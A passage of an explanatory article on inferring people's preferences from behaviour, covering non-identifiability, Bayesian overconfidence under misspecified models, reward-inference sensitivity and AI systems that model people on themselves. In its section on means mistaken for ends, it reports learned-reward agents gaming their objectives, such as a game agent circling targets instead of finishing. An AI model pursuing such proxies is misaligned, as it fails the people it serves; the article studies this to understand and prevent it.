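| Reversed | To avoid what her routine prescribes | She always picks the worst action |

Each absurd description needs only the policy and a few lines of code. Any description that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to generate the policy, so none can be much shorter than the absurd ones. The absurd descriptions therefore rank among the best when simpler descriptions are preferred.

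Reversing both the wants and the planner in the sensible description also leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program hardly any longer. Under the softmax rule with the original two-outcome preferences, an Ana who prefers coffee and has an action precision of −1 chooses tea with probability 0.8, as does an Ana who prefers tea and has a precision of +1. Modellers reasonably require precision to be positive, but the choices alone cannot confirm this assumption about people.

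In the last step, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible description is more complex than the simplest ones, and they support this with qualitative arguments. A sensible description has to specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures and between people, and nobody has yet found a simple procedure for inferring wants from behaviour.

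These arguments show that a sensible description is long, but they don't show that a shorter one exists. A complicated brain produces the behaviour, and the shortest program that reproduces that behaviour might contain the sensible split between wants and planning. The absurd descriptions would then be slightly longer, because they add something to that program. A similar argument would suggest that simplicity cannot separate the laws of physics from the initial conditions of the universe, which many scientists would doubt.

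Even so, simplicity would be a poor basis for confidence about Ana. Program length depends on the programming language, and under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves a description's probability. If a change of language made one description ten bits longer relative to another, the odds between them would shift by a factor of about a thousand. The reversed description also remains a problem whether or not the conjecture is true.

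*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites Armstrong and Mindermann for the claim that preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. This is correct if "alone" means without any assumption about how people plan. The ambiguity does not affect predictions of Ana's next cup, as was also true of the ambiguity between the strength of her preference and her action precision. It matters when the machine tries to give her something better than she would have chosen.

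### What can separate the explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Active inference already includes a strong assumption of this kind, that people favour actions with low expected free energy. This helps exclude descriptions like the reversed one, but it doesn't distinguish the tea-lover from the misinformed coffee-lover, because both satisfy it. The assumption may also be false. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that human behaviour is far more complex than any of the standard models, including the softmax rule. They define a model's "ambiguity" by grouping the reward functions that even unlimited data could not distinguish under that model. A stronger assumption can make these groups smaller and still lead to the wrong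 reward function.

Varying the situation is often more useful than watching for longer. If the assistant leaves the full jar on the counter where Ana can see it, a tea-lover would still choose tea with probability 0.8, but a coffee-lover would now choose it with probability 0.21. If Ana chooses tea, the probability that she prefers it rises from 50% to 79% in one evening. Some other belief could still explain her choice, such as that the coffee is decaffeinated.

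*Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* (Hahn, Wang and Wei, 2026) examines experiments where people estimate a quantity such as the angle of a bar. It studies how variation in these experiments helps researchers recover a person's prior (which angles the person expects) and loss function (how bad the person considers errors of different sizes). When sensory noise was low and the same on every trial, different combinations of prior and loss function explained the data equally well. A researcher who assumed the wrong loss function would therefore infer the wrong prior without seeing a worse fit.

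In one simulation by Hahn and colleagues, even 40,000 trials at a single noise level were not always enough to identify the loss function. Using four noise levels instead of one could help more than using twice as many trials. They found the same pattern in existing data from people judging angles. With 2,000 trials at one exposure time, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst loss functions generally differed by less than 5. With the same number of trials from two exposure times, the difference could exceed 20. Adding noise levels does not solve the problem for some models, including a common model of how people estimate time intervals. For that model, Hahn and colleagues suggest changing the range of intervals that people experience.

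These results depend on assuming that people are Bayesian observers whose loss functions belong to a known family. Armstrong and Mindermann make no such assumption. They argue that more varied observations need not reveal what a person wants, because a model of the person's planning that allows any kind of irrationality can fit behaviour in a new situation as easily as in an old one.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that even a competent AI agent with known goals can be unpredictable in a new situation. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and an observer knows exactly how each one turns out. Two causal models of the disease fit all these observations. If patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure, the first treatment is better under one model and the second is better under the other. Bellot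 and colleagues calculate that the average advantage the AI expects from the second treatment could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the observer cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

Ana could also say, "I thought we were out of coffee." In practice this would probably settle the question, but only because listeners assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that people's reports of their own values can change with something as minor as the order of the questions.

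Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the agent. They imagine a poker player who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want to win and be judging her opponent's cards by the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be judging his cards by his confident manner. She calls in both cases, even though the goals are opposites. Reading the algorithm in her head might reveal which goal she has, if we knew what its variables stood for.

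People do infer each other's wants, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share priors that they did not learn from observation and that go beyond simplicity. Giving a machine the same priors is a promising approach, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People can also agree and be wrong. If everyone assumes that adults know what is in their own cupboards, everyone will misread Ana in the same way.

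### Where the certainty comes from

Watching Ana drink tea doesn't change the odds between the two explanations, so any certainty about which one is right has to come from the prior. Suppose one assistant starts 95% sure that Ana is the tea-lover rather than the misinformed coffee-lover, and another starts at 50%. After a year in which she drinks tea and never opens the jar, they will still be at 95% and 50%. The 95% is well calibrated only if about 95% of people in Ana's position prefer tea, and watching her provides no evidence of that. An assistant that never considers whether she might be mistaken has in effect given the true explanation a prior of zero, which is how it reached 99.99% in a week.

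If an assistant reports only "Ana prefers tea", or even "95%, based on 365 evenings", a reader will assume that the confidence comes from the evenings. Designers could check this by rerunning the inference with different priors. If the answer changes as much as the priors do, the data do not distinguish between the explanations, and the system should report every explanation that still fits. For Ana, it would report that she either dislikes coffee or thinks there is none left, and it could find out more by showing her the coffee jar.

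## Why does certainty grow when the true explanation is missing from the model?

Watching Ana drink tea could not show whether she was a tea-lover or a misinformed coffee-lover, because both explanations gave each cup the same probability. When two explanations give the cups different probabilities, every evening shifts the odds between them, even if neither is true. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the assistant's list with one another, so if they all predict badly, the one that predicts least badly still gains on the others as the evenings pass. Because the probabilities must add up to one, that hypothesis eventually has nearly all of the total.

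### The closest hypothesis takes all the probability

In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) showed that, under certain conditions, even when the model is wrong, all the posterior probability ends up inside a particular set of hypotheses as data accumulate. This set depends on the model, the prior and the process that really produces the data. It contains only the true value if the model is right, but may contain several values if the model is wrong.

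Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, describe where the probability goes in models with a fixed number of continuous parameters. The posterior shrinks to the point with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. For a person's actions, the divergence of a hypothesis $g$ is

$$D_{KL}[\,p\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid g)\,] = \sum_a p(a)\,\log \frac{p(a)}{P(a \mid g)}$$

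where $p(a)$ is how often the person really takes action $a$, and $P(a \mid g)$ is the probability that the hypothesis gives to it. The divergence is large if the hypothesis gives a low probability to something the person often does.

This quantity appears because of the way evidence accumulates. Each action adds $\log P(a \mid g_1) - \log P(a \mid g_2)$ to the log odds between two goals. Over many actions, the average of these additions approaches a fixed number, so that

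$$\frac{1}{T}\,\log \frac{P(g_1 \mid a_1, \dots, a_T)}{P(g_2 \mid a_1, \dots, a_T)} \;\to\; D_{KL}[\,p\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid g_2)\,] - D_{KL}[\,p\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid g_1)\,]$$

How fast certainty grows depends only on the difference between the two hypotheses' divergences. Two terrible hypotheses therefore produce certainty as quickly as two excellent ones if that difference is the same. With enough observations, any constant nonzero difference makes the odds arbitrarily large.

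Adding parameters to a model does not necessarily solve this problem. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) found that the posterior also concentrates near the points closest to the truth in models with infinitely many parameters. The problem remains if the model cannot represent the truth, and a model can have many parameters without including the one it needs.

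### Ana after twenty evenings, and after fifty

Ana has tea on 60% of evenings. The table compares this with what the two goals on the assistant's list predict. It also includes a third hypothesis, not on the list, that she tosses a coin.

| Hypothesis | Predicted share of tea | Divergence from Ana's real 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers tea | 80% | 0.105 |
| Prefers coffee | 20% | 0.382 |
| Tosses a coin (not on the list) | 50% | 0.020 |

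"Prefers tea" is closer than "prefers coffee" by 0.277, so its odds grow by a factor of about 1.3 on an average evening. After 20 evenings with 12 teas and 8 coffees, a difference of four, the odds are 256 to 1 in favor of "prefers tea", a probability of 0.996. After 50 evenings with 30 teas and 20 coffees, the odds are about a million to one.

If someone really did prefer tea and chose it 80% of the time, the assistant would reach odds of a million to one in about 17 evenings. The assistant's certainty about Ana therefore still grows, but her working hours slow that growth to a third of its normal rate.

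The winning hypothesis describes her poorly, and an assistant that acts on it will be wrong every evening she works late. Even the coin toss describes her better. If it had been on the list with an equal prior, it would have led "prefers tea" by 68 to 1 after the same 50 evenings.

The assistant's forecasts get worse as it learns. At the start, with both goals at even odds, it gives tea a 50% chance on the next evening, which is 10 points too low. After 50 evenings it gives tea an 80% chance, which is 20 points too high. It would forecast best if it always gave "prefers tea" a probability of two-thirds and "prefers coffee" one-third, since 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6. But its model assumes that a single goal explains every evening, and under that assumption 50 evenings are more than enough to identify the goal. A different updating rule might therefore produce better forecasts. Bervoets,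 Faure and Renou, working in Berk's framework, identify a way in which departing from Bayes' rule may benefit a learner whose candidate models may all be wrong.

Suppose the designers give the assistant a finer model, in which Ana's chance of choosing tea can be anything from 0 to 1. The posterior now settles around 60%. After a year, the assistant is about 95% sure that the figure lies between 55% and 65%, and its forecasts are right on average. If her late evenings fall at random, nothing in the sequence of drinks contradicts this model. The assistant has measured the frequency correctly, but it concludes with great confidence that Ana has a mild, fixed liking for tea, so it will still put out the wrong drink whenever she works late.

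The stated range can be wrong too. With a correct model and enough data, a 95% credible interval (a range to which the posterior gives 95% probability) contains the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that this can fail when the model is wrong. In their example, the model wrongly assumes that measurements have a variance of 1. The posterior centres on the correct mean, but its width reflects the assumed variance. If the real standard deviation is 3, a 95% interval contains the mean only about 49% of the time. More data won't help, because the interval and the typical error shrink at the same rate. If the real spread is smaller than the model assumes, the interval is too wide. A wrong model can therefore make a system too cautious as well as too confident, and the posterior alone doesn't show which has happened.

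### When two wrong goals are equally close

Suppose that Ana works late on half of all evenings, at random, and so has tea half the time. Both goals then have a divergence of 0.223 from the truth, so on average the evidence favours neither.

In fact it usually becomes almost certain of one of them. Its log odds depend on the number of teas minus the number of coffees, which drifts up and down like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The typical gap grows with the square root of the number of evenings. After 100 evenings it averages about 8 cups, and a gap that size gives odds of about 65,000 to 1.

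The assistant is more than 99% sure of a goal once the gap reaches four cups. After 100 evenings, the gap is at least that large about 76% of the time. In a thousand households with people just like Ana, chance alone would leave about 380 assistants more than 99% sure that their person prefers tea, about 380 just as sure of coffee, and only about 80 at even odds.

Longer observation makes this worse. After 1,000 evenings, about 92% of the assistants would be more than 99% sure. But in a fair game the gap keeps returning to zero, so an assistant would eventually move from near-certainty about tea to near-certainty about coffee and back, with no change in Ana's habits. Berk includes an example of a posterior that never converges to any limiting distribution. Berk's 1970 paper, *Consistency a Posteriori*, gives conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single point even though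 the model is wrong. The 2012 theorem by Kleijn and van der Vaart likewise assumes a single closest point.

Exact ties must be rare, but near ties have the same effect for a long time. If Ana had tea on 51% of evenings, chance would outweigh the small systematic advantage of "prefers tea" for about 2,500 evenings, or nearly seven years. Chance matters early on even for the original Ana, who has tea on 60% of evenings. If her late evenings fall at random, her first 20 evenings have about a 6% chance of including at least 12 coffees. The assistant would then favour coffee by at least 256 to 1.

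### Wrong assumptions about the options

A model can also be wrong about what a person was able to choose. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, fuller packet will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

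Under the softmax rule, the probability of an action depends on the scores of all the alternatives, so an assistant with the wrong list of alternatives misjudges how much each choice reveals. Suppose Ana drinks tea for ten evenings because it is the only drink in the house. She would have drunk tea whichever drink she wanted, so the ten cups carry no information about her taste. But an assistant that thinks she could have had coffee multiplies the odds that she prefers tea by four each evening, and ends up at about a million to one.

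Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares, with lava on some squares. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to her, and a robot inferred from it how much she minded lava and how much she minded taking a long time. The robot did this once with the correct list of her possible routes and once with a wrong list. The researchers compared how uncertain the two resulting beliefs were and measured the robot's regret, which is how much worse it did by the person's real standards when it planned with the wrong list. For each of five kinds of error, they drew 24 pairs of lists at random.

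When the person's best route was on both lists, the robot tended to be overconfident if its list omitted some of her options and underconfident if its list included extra ones. The median regret was zero for all five kinds, so in a typical trial these errors did not make the robot do worse.

The serious failures came when each list had routes that the other lacked and only the robot's list had the best route. Mean regret in these cases was 2.06, compared with 0.23 or less for the other kinds, and the worst single case reached 24.7. With only 24 trials and a standard deviation of 6.4, that mean depends on a few extreme cases and is a rough estimate at best, but the mechanism is clear. The person has only bad routes to choose from and takes the least bad one. The robot thinks she turned down shorter routes with less lava, so it infers that she wants long routes with plenty of lava, the opposite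 of what she wants.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming many options. If the robot's list includes everything the person could have done, and she had at least two options, then the list must contain something worse than her choice, and the complete reversal cannot occur. This does not protect Ana in a house without coffee, because she has only one option. The assistant's list is too long, and if she really prefers coffee, the assistant becomes almost certain of the opposite. The over- and underconfidence in the grids may therefore not occur in other settings. Freedman and colleagues also describe randomly drawn lists as unrealistic.

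In a fifth grid, the simulated person had another natural bias, considering only routes that ended at the goal and overlooking one that avoided lava altogether. The robot's belief was then less certain than it should have been, but the regret was still 0.67, so a system can misread a person badly without being overconfident.

### How accurate does the model of the person have to be?

Every model of a person leaves something out, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred goal. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports mixed results. It measures model error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a person's real behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts, and reward error by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. The method picks the single best-fitting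 reward instead of computing a posterior, but this makes little difference with plenty of data, since both converge on the reward whose predictions are closest to the person's real behaviour.

A negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any model and any set of observations, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose true reward is far from the inferred one, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This hypothetical person is highly artificial, behaving exactly as the model predicts except in tiny bands around the actions that the observer happened to record.

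The good news depends on a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if raising a reward parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. Under this condition,

$$E\big[\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\,\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; E_s\big[\,D_{KL}[\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,]\,\big]$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward parameter and $\theta^*$ the true one, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed behaviour and $\pi^*$ the real behaviour, $s$ is the situation, and $c$ is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. A model with half the average divergence has half the upper limit on the expected error. The condition can fail in quite ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which stepping up is the best move if the reward is low or high, but not if it is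 in between.

They then tested whether the error in the inferred reward stays in proportion to the error in the model of the person in practice. In small grids, a simulated person either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future, and the program had to infer the value of reaching the goal. In *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft gently, the program had to infer where the landing pad was. In both settings, the error in the reward stayed small when the error in the model was small. The researchers also collected games from ten people, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. The inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation.

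These tests are encouraging, but they were easy in two ways. Each had only one unknown number to infer, whereas a person's wants have many parts. The model of the human players also improved by moving straight towards their real behaviour, which a designer could arrange only if they already knew that behaviour.

The formal limit can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues give a formula for how far behaviour can diverge when the model has the wrong discount factor, the number that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula allows a divergence of up to 500. By comparison, the assistant's model of Ana, which leaves out her working hours, has a divergence of 1.61 on late evenings and 0.22 on the others.

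Skalse and Abate used a stricter definition in their 2023 paper, calling a model robust to an error only if, given unlimited data, the inferred reward is certain to be equivalent to the true one. The assumption that people always act optimally is not robust to any error. The softmax rule is more robust, since it finds a reward with the right best actions as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. It can even recover the full ranking of possible behaviours when the assumed action precision is wrong. This does not rule out the overconfidence that an exaggerated precision causes after a few evenings, because the theorem covers what the system eventually learns, not how sure it is along the way.

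None of the standard models was robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the world. The 2023 paper said that values close to the truth would presumably lead to similar rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that they need not. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where functions at 0 rank all behaviour identically and functions at 0.5 are close to unrelated. If the assumed discount factor or account of how actions change the world is off by any amount, however small, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

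Suppose a reward function gives a reward of 950 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 values the later penalty at 950, so the two cancel and it behaves as if neither existed. An agent with a factor of 0.96 values the penalty at 960, so entering the room brings a net loss of 10. Scaling up the reward and penalty together scales up this loss, which can then outweigh everything else in the reward function. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.95 cannot tell from behaviour whether the reward function contains the pair.

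Skalse and Abate also proved that no behavioural model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward is robust to small changes in the observed behaviour. This matters because an observer always estimates behaviour from a limited sample. For example, someone who slightly prefers tea behaves almost identically to someone who slightly prefers coffee. Their measure of error ignores how strongly a person cares, so confusing the two counts as a large error even though neither person would much mind getting the wrong drink.

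Skalse and Abate object that the squared distance Hong and colleagues use can be tiny between two reward functions that rank everything in opposite orders. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which is rarely the case, and leave open how often log-concavity holds. These objections are fair, but the two sets of results do not conflict, because Hong and colleagues bound the average error under a condition that may fail, while Skalse and Abate show that there is no worst-case guarantee without extra conditions. They agree that restricting the possible reward functions, for example by excluding those with huge rewards that cancel out, might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the restriction does not also exclude the true reward.

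These papers are about reward functions, and expected free energy doesn't appear in any of the proofs. The difference between the two doesn't matter in Ana's kitchen, where there is no ambiguity. Similar problems seem likely when people also act to gain information, but the proofs don't establish this.

### Means mistaken for ends

A more recent paper, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), examines how much damage a particular misreading can do once a machine acts on it. It begins with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she would rather have ice cream but is thinking of her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream. Similarly, Ana may drink coffee on late evenings only to stay awake, in which case help with finishing her work might serve her better.

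One might think it fairly harmless to reward a machine for the means as well as the end, since the means at least lead in the right direction. Marklund and colleagues prove that this can produce the worst possible result. Their example has three states:

- a common state, worth nothing, where the agent spends most of its time;
- an intermediate state, which costs 1 for each step spent there and is the only way to the goal;
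- the goal, which is worth a large amount $M$ and sends the agent back to the common state.

An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. It can stay in the intermediate state for any number of steps.

With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, an agent that always moves on earns an average of 0.97 per step. Suppose the machine has learned a slightly wrong reward function, which assigns 5 to the intermediate state because that state leads somewhere good. Under this function, staying there earns 5 per step, while going round the whole cycle earns about 1.03. The machine therefore stops one step short of the goal and stays there, and the person's actual reward is $-1$ per step, the lowest average possible.

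The degree of confusion is the share of the learned reward that reflects what a state leads to rather than what it is worth in itself. However small this share is, the machine gets stuck in the intermediate state if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

A common method of learning rewards can cause the confusion on its own. People say which of two short sequences they prefer, and the method assumes that they judge only by the rewards within each sequence. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider where each sequence leads, as someone buying a car considers how well it will age. With unlimited comparisons of single steps, the method then learns the anticipated future value of each state and treats it as the reward. In the three-state example, a machine trained this way again gets the lowest possible average reward.

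The theorem about getting stuck applies only to this small example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of confusion to be too narrow for real settings. They do point to a similar failure in an earlier experiment, which used a learned reward function to train a program to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to use a ladder to reach a key, but the program climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In *Private Eye*, another game from that experiment, the program kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. Hand-written rewards have had similar effects. In a boat-racing game that rewarded hitting targets along the course, a program circled the same targets and never finished the lap. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps prompting patients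 to resist a compulsion for a minute and never moves on to the longer periods that would cure them.

An active-inference system could make the same mistake. Its model of a person scores whole sequences of actions, so it can in principle represent getting coffee as a step towards finishing work. But if it assumes that she plans only one step ahead when she plans several, it has to attribute her choice to a liking for coffee itself.

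The confusion between means and ends is harder to detect than the error in Ana's case. "Prefers tea" fits her behaviour badly, and anyone who compared its 80% with her 60% could notice. In the comparisons of single steps, the wrong reward function predicts people's choices perfectly, with zero divergence from their behaviour, so testing it against those choices would not reveal the error.

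## What goes wrong when an AI uses its own model to simulate a person?

A system that infers a person's goals needs a model of that person. Designers can write one by hand, like the two fixed tastes on the assistant's list, or train one on records of human behaviour. It takes less effort to reuse the system's model of itself. The system finds the goal that would lead it to act as Ana does, and assigns her that goal. This risks egocentric projection, which means carrying one's own preferences, beliefs or model structure into a model of someone else.

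### Simulation theory

The idea comes from a dispute about how people understand one another. Theory-theory holds that people rely on general rules about minds, mostly without being able to state them. One such rule is that someone who wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about will usually take that action. Simulation theory holds that people can mostly do without such rules, because they can try things out on their own minds. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed simulation theory in 1986, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997). Alvin Goldman's *Simulating Minds* (2006) is the most complete statement of it.

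On this account, a chess player predicts her opponent's next move by imagining that she has the opponent's beliefs and goals. She uses them in her own decision-making, reaches a decision without acting on it, and attributes that decision to the opponent. Goldman adds that she must notice and classify the imagined state before she can attribute it.

The method goes wrong if the simulator's own beliefs and goals get into the simulation. Goldman explains egocentric errors by saying that people have to "quarantine" their own mental states, which takes effort, and that they often fail. Simulation theorists also hold that people make no adjustment by default, so they start by assuming that others share their beliefs and desires. A standard example is the curse of knowledge, the tendency to assume that other people know what we know.

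Simulation theorists cite the frequency of such errors as evidence for their view, but it is weak evidence, because someone who relied on a theory would make the same errors if they used their own beliefs as a quick guide to other people's. De Vignemont and Mercier (2016), in *Under Influence*, argue that simulation should also cause the opposite error, in which people mistake someone else's belief for their own.

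*Against Simulation* (Saxe, 2005) uses the mistakes people make when predicting others to argue against the theory that they predict by simulation. If observers ran other people's decisions through their own minds, they would reproduce the biases they share with those people, but their predictions go wrong in ways that simulation does not explain. Young children, for instance, tend to treat not knowing something as the same as getting it wrong, whereas a child who simulated ignorance would expect a guess, which is sometimes right. Saxe concludes that people use an intuitive theory of how minds work. Simulationists reply that the observers may have simulated correctly from the wrong inputs, but that defence could explain almost any error.

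Many theorists now think that people do both. An engineer can build a simulator either way, but the dispute weakens one argument for building one. Some designers cite human simulation as a reason to expect the method to work, especially mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal acts and when it watches another act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the evidence linking these neurons to understanding actions as correlational, and the evidence from people with damage to this system as inconclusive.

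### Preferences, beliefs and structure

When an AI simulates Ana, it can project its own preferences, beliefs or model structure onto her. These lead to different mistakes, some much easier to correct than others.

Suppose the assistant's preferences give no weight to quiet. If it projects them onto Ana, it will assume that she doesn't mind the coffee grinder running at ten at night. Her reactions can correct this assumption, because the assistant's model can represent the possibility that she minds the noise.

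Projected beliefs are harder to spot because the resulting error looks like a mistake about preferences. The assistant knows that the coffee jar is full, but Ana makes tea because she thinks it is empty. If the assistant assumes that she knows the jar is full, it will wrongly infer that she prefers tea. To correct this error, it needs a separate variable for what Ana believes about the jar, and evidence that distinguishes a false belief from a preference for tea.

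Errors in the model's structure are the hardest to correct. A machine that never gets tired doesn't need a variable for tiredness in its own model. If it models Ana by copying that model and adjusting the values, the copy will lack the variable too, and no adjustment to the other values can make up for it.

A model that includes Ana's taste for tea but not her working hours can at best forecast a 60% chance of tea every evening, which leaves an average surprise of 0.67. Adding her working hours would let it predict every cup, with a surprise of zero.

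*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026) states that an observer can make inferences about something only if it can construct a state representation that keeps enough information about that thing. The paper is a speculative theory without experiments, but this condition holds for any system with a fixed state space. An observer may see Ana yawn over her laptop every Tuesday and still infer nothing from it, because nothing in the observer's model depends on it.

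### A worked example of a self-centred prior

Even a projected preference can survive a lot of evidence if the machine trusts it too much. Let the number $v$ say how much someone cares about a quiet kitchen. The AI's own value is 0 and Ana's is 2. Each evening, her reactions give a noisy reading of her value with a standard deviation of 1. The AI starts with a belief about her that is centred on its own value and has a standard deviation of $s$. After $n$ readings with an average of $\bar x$, Bayes' rule gives

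$$\hat v = \frac{n\,\bar x + v_{\text{self}}/s^2}{n + 1/s^2}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n + 1/s^2}}$$

The AI's own value therefore has the same weight as $1/s^2$ readings. If $s$ is 0.1, that equals 100 evenings of watching Ana. The table shows the result after 20 evenings whose readings average exactly 2.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimate of Ana's value | Stated standard deviation | Distance from the truth, in stated standard deviations |
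|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 18 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.22 | 0.4 |

Both versions of the AI had data from the same evenings. The estimate from the version with the narrow prior is badly wrong, yet more than twice as precise as the other version's.

This happens because the standard deviation depends only on the number of readings and the width of the prior, not on the readings' values. The AI would report a standard deviation of 0.09 whether the readings averaged 0, as it expected, or 2. With the narrow prior, the true value would come within two reported standard deviations of the estimate only after 9,900 evenings, or about 27 years.

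The AI can easily avoid this particular failure by allowing a small chance that Ana is not much like it. Suppose it gives a 99% probability to the narrow prior and 1% to the wide one. Five evenings with an average reading of 2 would raise the wide prior's probability to 92%. By the twentieth evening, the AI would have almost completely abandoned the narrow prior and would estimate her value at 1.90.

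This works because the wide prior covers Ana's real value. An AI that gave the same 1% to a wider range of tastes in drinks would learn nothing about her working hours.

### Designs that model others on themselves

Several existing systems use projection deliberately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma program that Albarracin and colleagues built, an agent's model of its partner has the same state space, the same link between states and observations and the same inference machinery as its own. The agent infers only parameters such as the partner's bias towards cooperation. Albarracin and colleagues say this keeps the two perspectives consistent, since both models describe the environment in the same way. They also describe a 2024 system by Matsumura and others in which robots reuse a matching model to simulate another agent's perspective while moving around, and can choose actions that lower the other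 agent's expected free energy.

The shared state space in the Prisoner's Dilemma contains only the four joint outcomes of a round. The particle filter, a separate part of the program that predicts the partner's moves, doesn't represent the round number either. Suppose a partner cooperated on even-numbered rounds and defected on odd ones, while the agent always made the same move. The partner would be perfectly predictable, but the filter could do no better than forecast cooperation at about 50% every round, as if the partner were acting at random.

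Pöppel, Kahl and Kopp (2021), in *Resonating Minds*, go further and have the agent reuse its own choices. Their agents cook together in a simulated kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*. To infer what its partner is trying to do, an agent works out what it would do itself, in the same situation, for each intention and goal. It then assumes that the partner would take that action with probability

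$$P(a^* \mid i, g, o) = \alpha$$

where $a^*$ is the agent's own choice, $i$ is the intention (such as fetching a plate), $g$ is the goal (such as tomato soup), and $o$ is what the agent currently observes. The parameter $\alpha$ says how similar the agent assumes its partner to be, and Pöppel and colleagues set it to 0.9 in their tests.

They chose this shortcut because it saves computation. The usual softmax rule needs an estimate of the future value of every action, which can take too long in a kitchen where the partner is already moving. But the shortcut discards information. Softmax treats small mistakes as more likely than large ones, whereas $\alpha$ measures only whether the person did what the agent would have done. If someone takes the long way round to the onions because the floor is wet, the route may match the agent's route to the plates, and the agent will conclude that the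 person wants a plate.

The agent's confidence also depends on $\alpha$. If Ana's assistant used the same rule with two drinks and $\alpha = 0.9$, one cup would shift the odds between the two goals by a factor of nine, compared with four in the original example.

A second feature of the kitchen design limits this overconfidence. After each update, the agent passes its beliefs through another softmax, which is meant to help it react quickly if the partner changes course. With two possible soups and the setting used in the tests, this also keeps the agent from being more than about 88% sure which soup its partner is making, apart from the effect of a small noise term.

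The agents also let the intentions they inferred in their partners influence their own, which Pöppel and colleagues call belief resonance. This resembles the confusion that de Vignemont and Mercier expect from simulation. When only one agent knew the orders, belief resonance let the other pick them up from its partner's behaviour, and team scores recovered in four of the five kitchens, often nearly to the level reached when both knew. But scores fell substantially when both agents were highly susceptible to each other. An agent that reads its own habits into a partner may infer the wrong intention and then adopt it.

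Pöppel and colleagues averaged over 20 episodes for each condition, so the scores are reasonably stable. But every partner ran the same program with different settings or knowledge, and asking "what would I do?" works very well for predicting a near copy of oneself. The researchers themselves note that most artificial agents do best in simulations with partners very similar to themselves. We can therefore learn little from these results about how the similarity assumption would work with a human cook.

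### The gridworld experiment of Kuhn and colleagues

*Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) proposes the most literal version of the idea. A machine would identify the agents in its surroundings and work out what they are trying to do, without anyone pointing them out or recording their actions. It would do this by looking for things whose behaviour it can predict with a variation on its own decision-making. The long-term aim is for the machine to combine the policy it infers with its own, so that it would tend to care for the agents around it.

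One method starts with an agent trained on an unrelated task and copies three of its neural networks. The encoder turns an image of the world into a hidden state, the transition model predicts the state each action would lead to, and the value network scores states. The copies become the starting point for a model of another agent. The system estimates how likely that agent is to take each action, predicts what would follow, and adjusts the networks so that its overall prediction matches what happens next.

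Two penalties restrict the adjustment. One grows with the squared distance between the adjusted network weights and the original ones, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on the machine's own weights. The other grows with the entropy of the predicted actions, which pushes the system towards predicting a single action instead of spreading its prediction over several.

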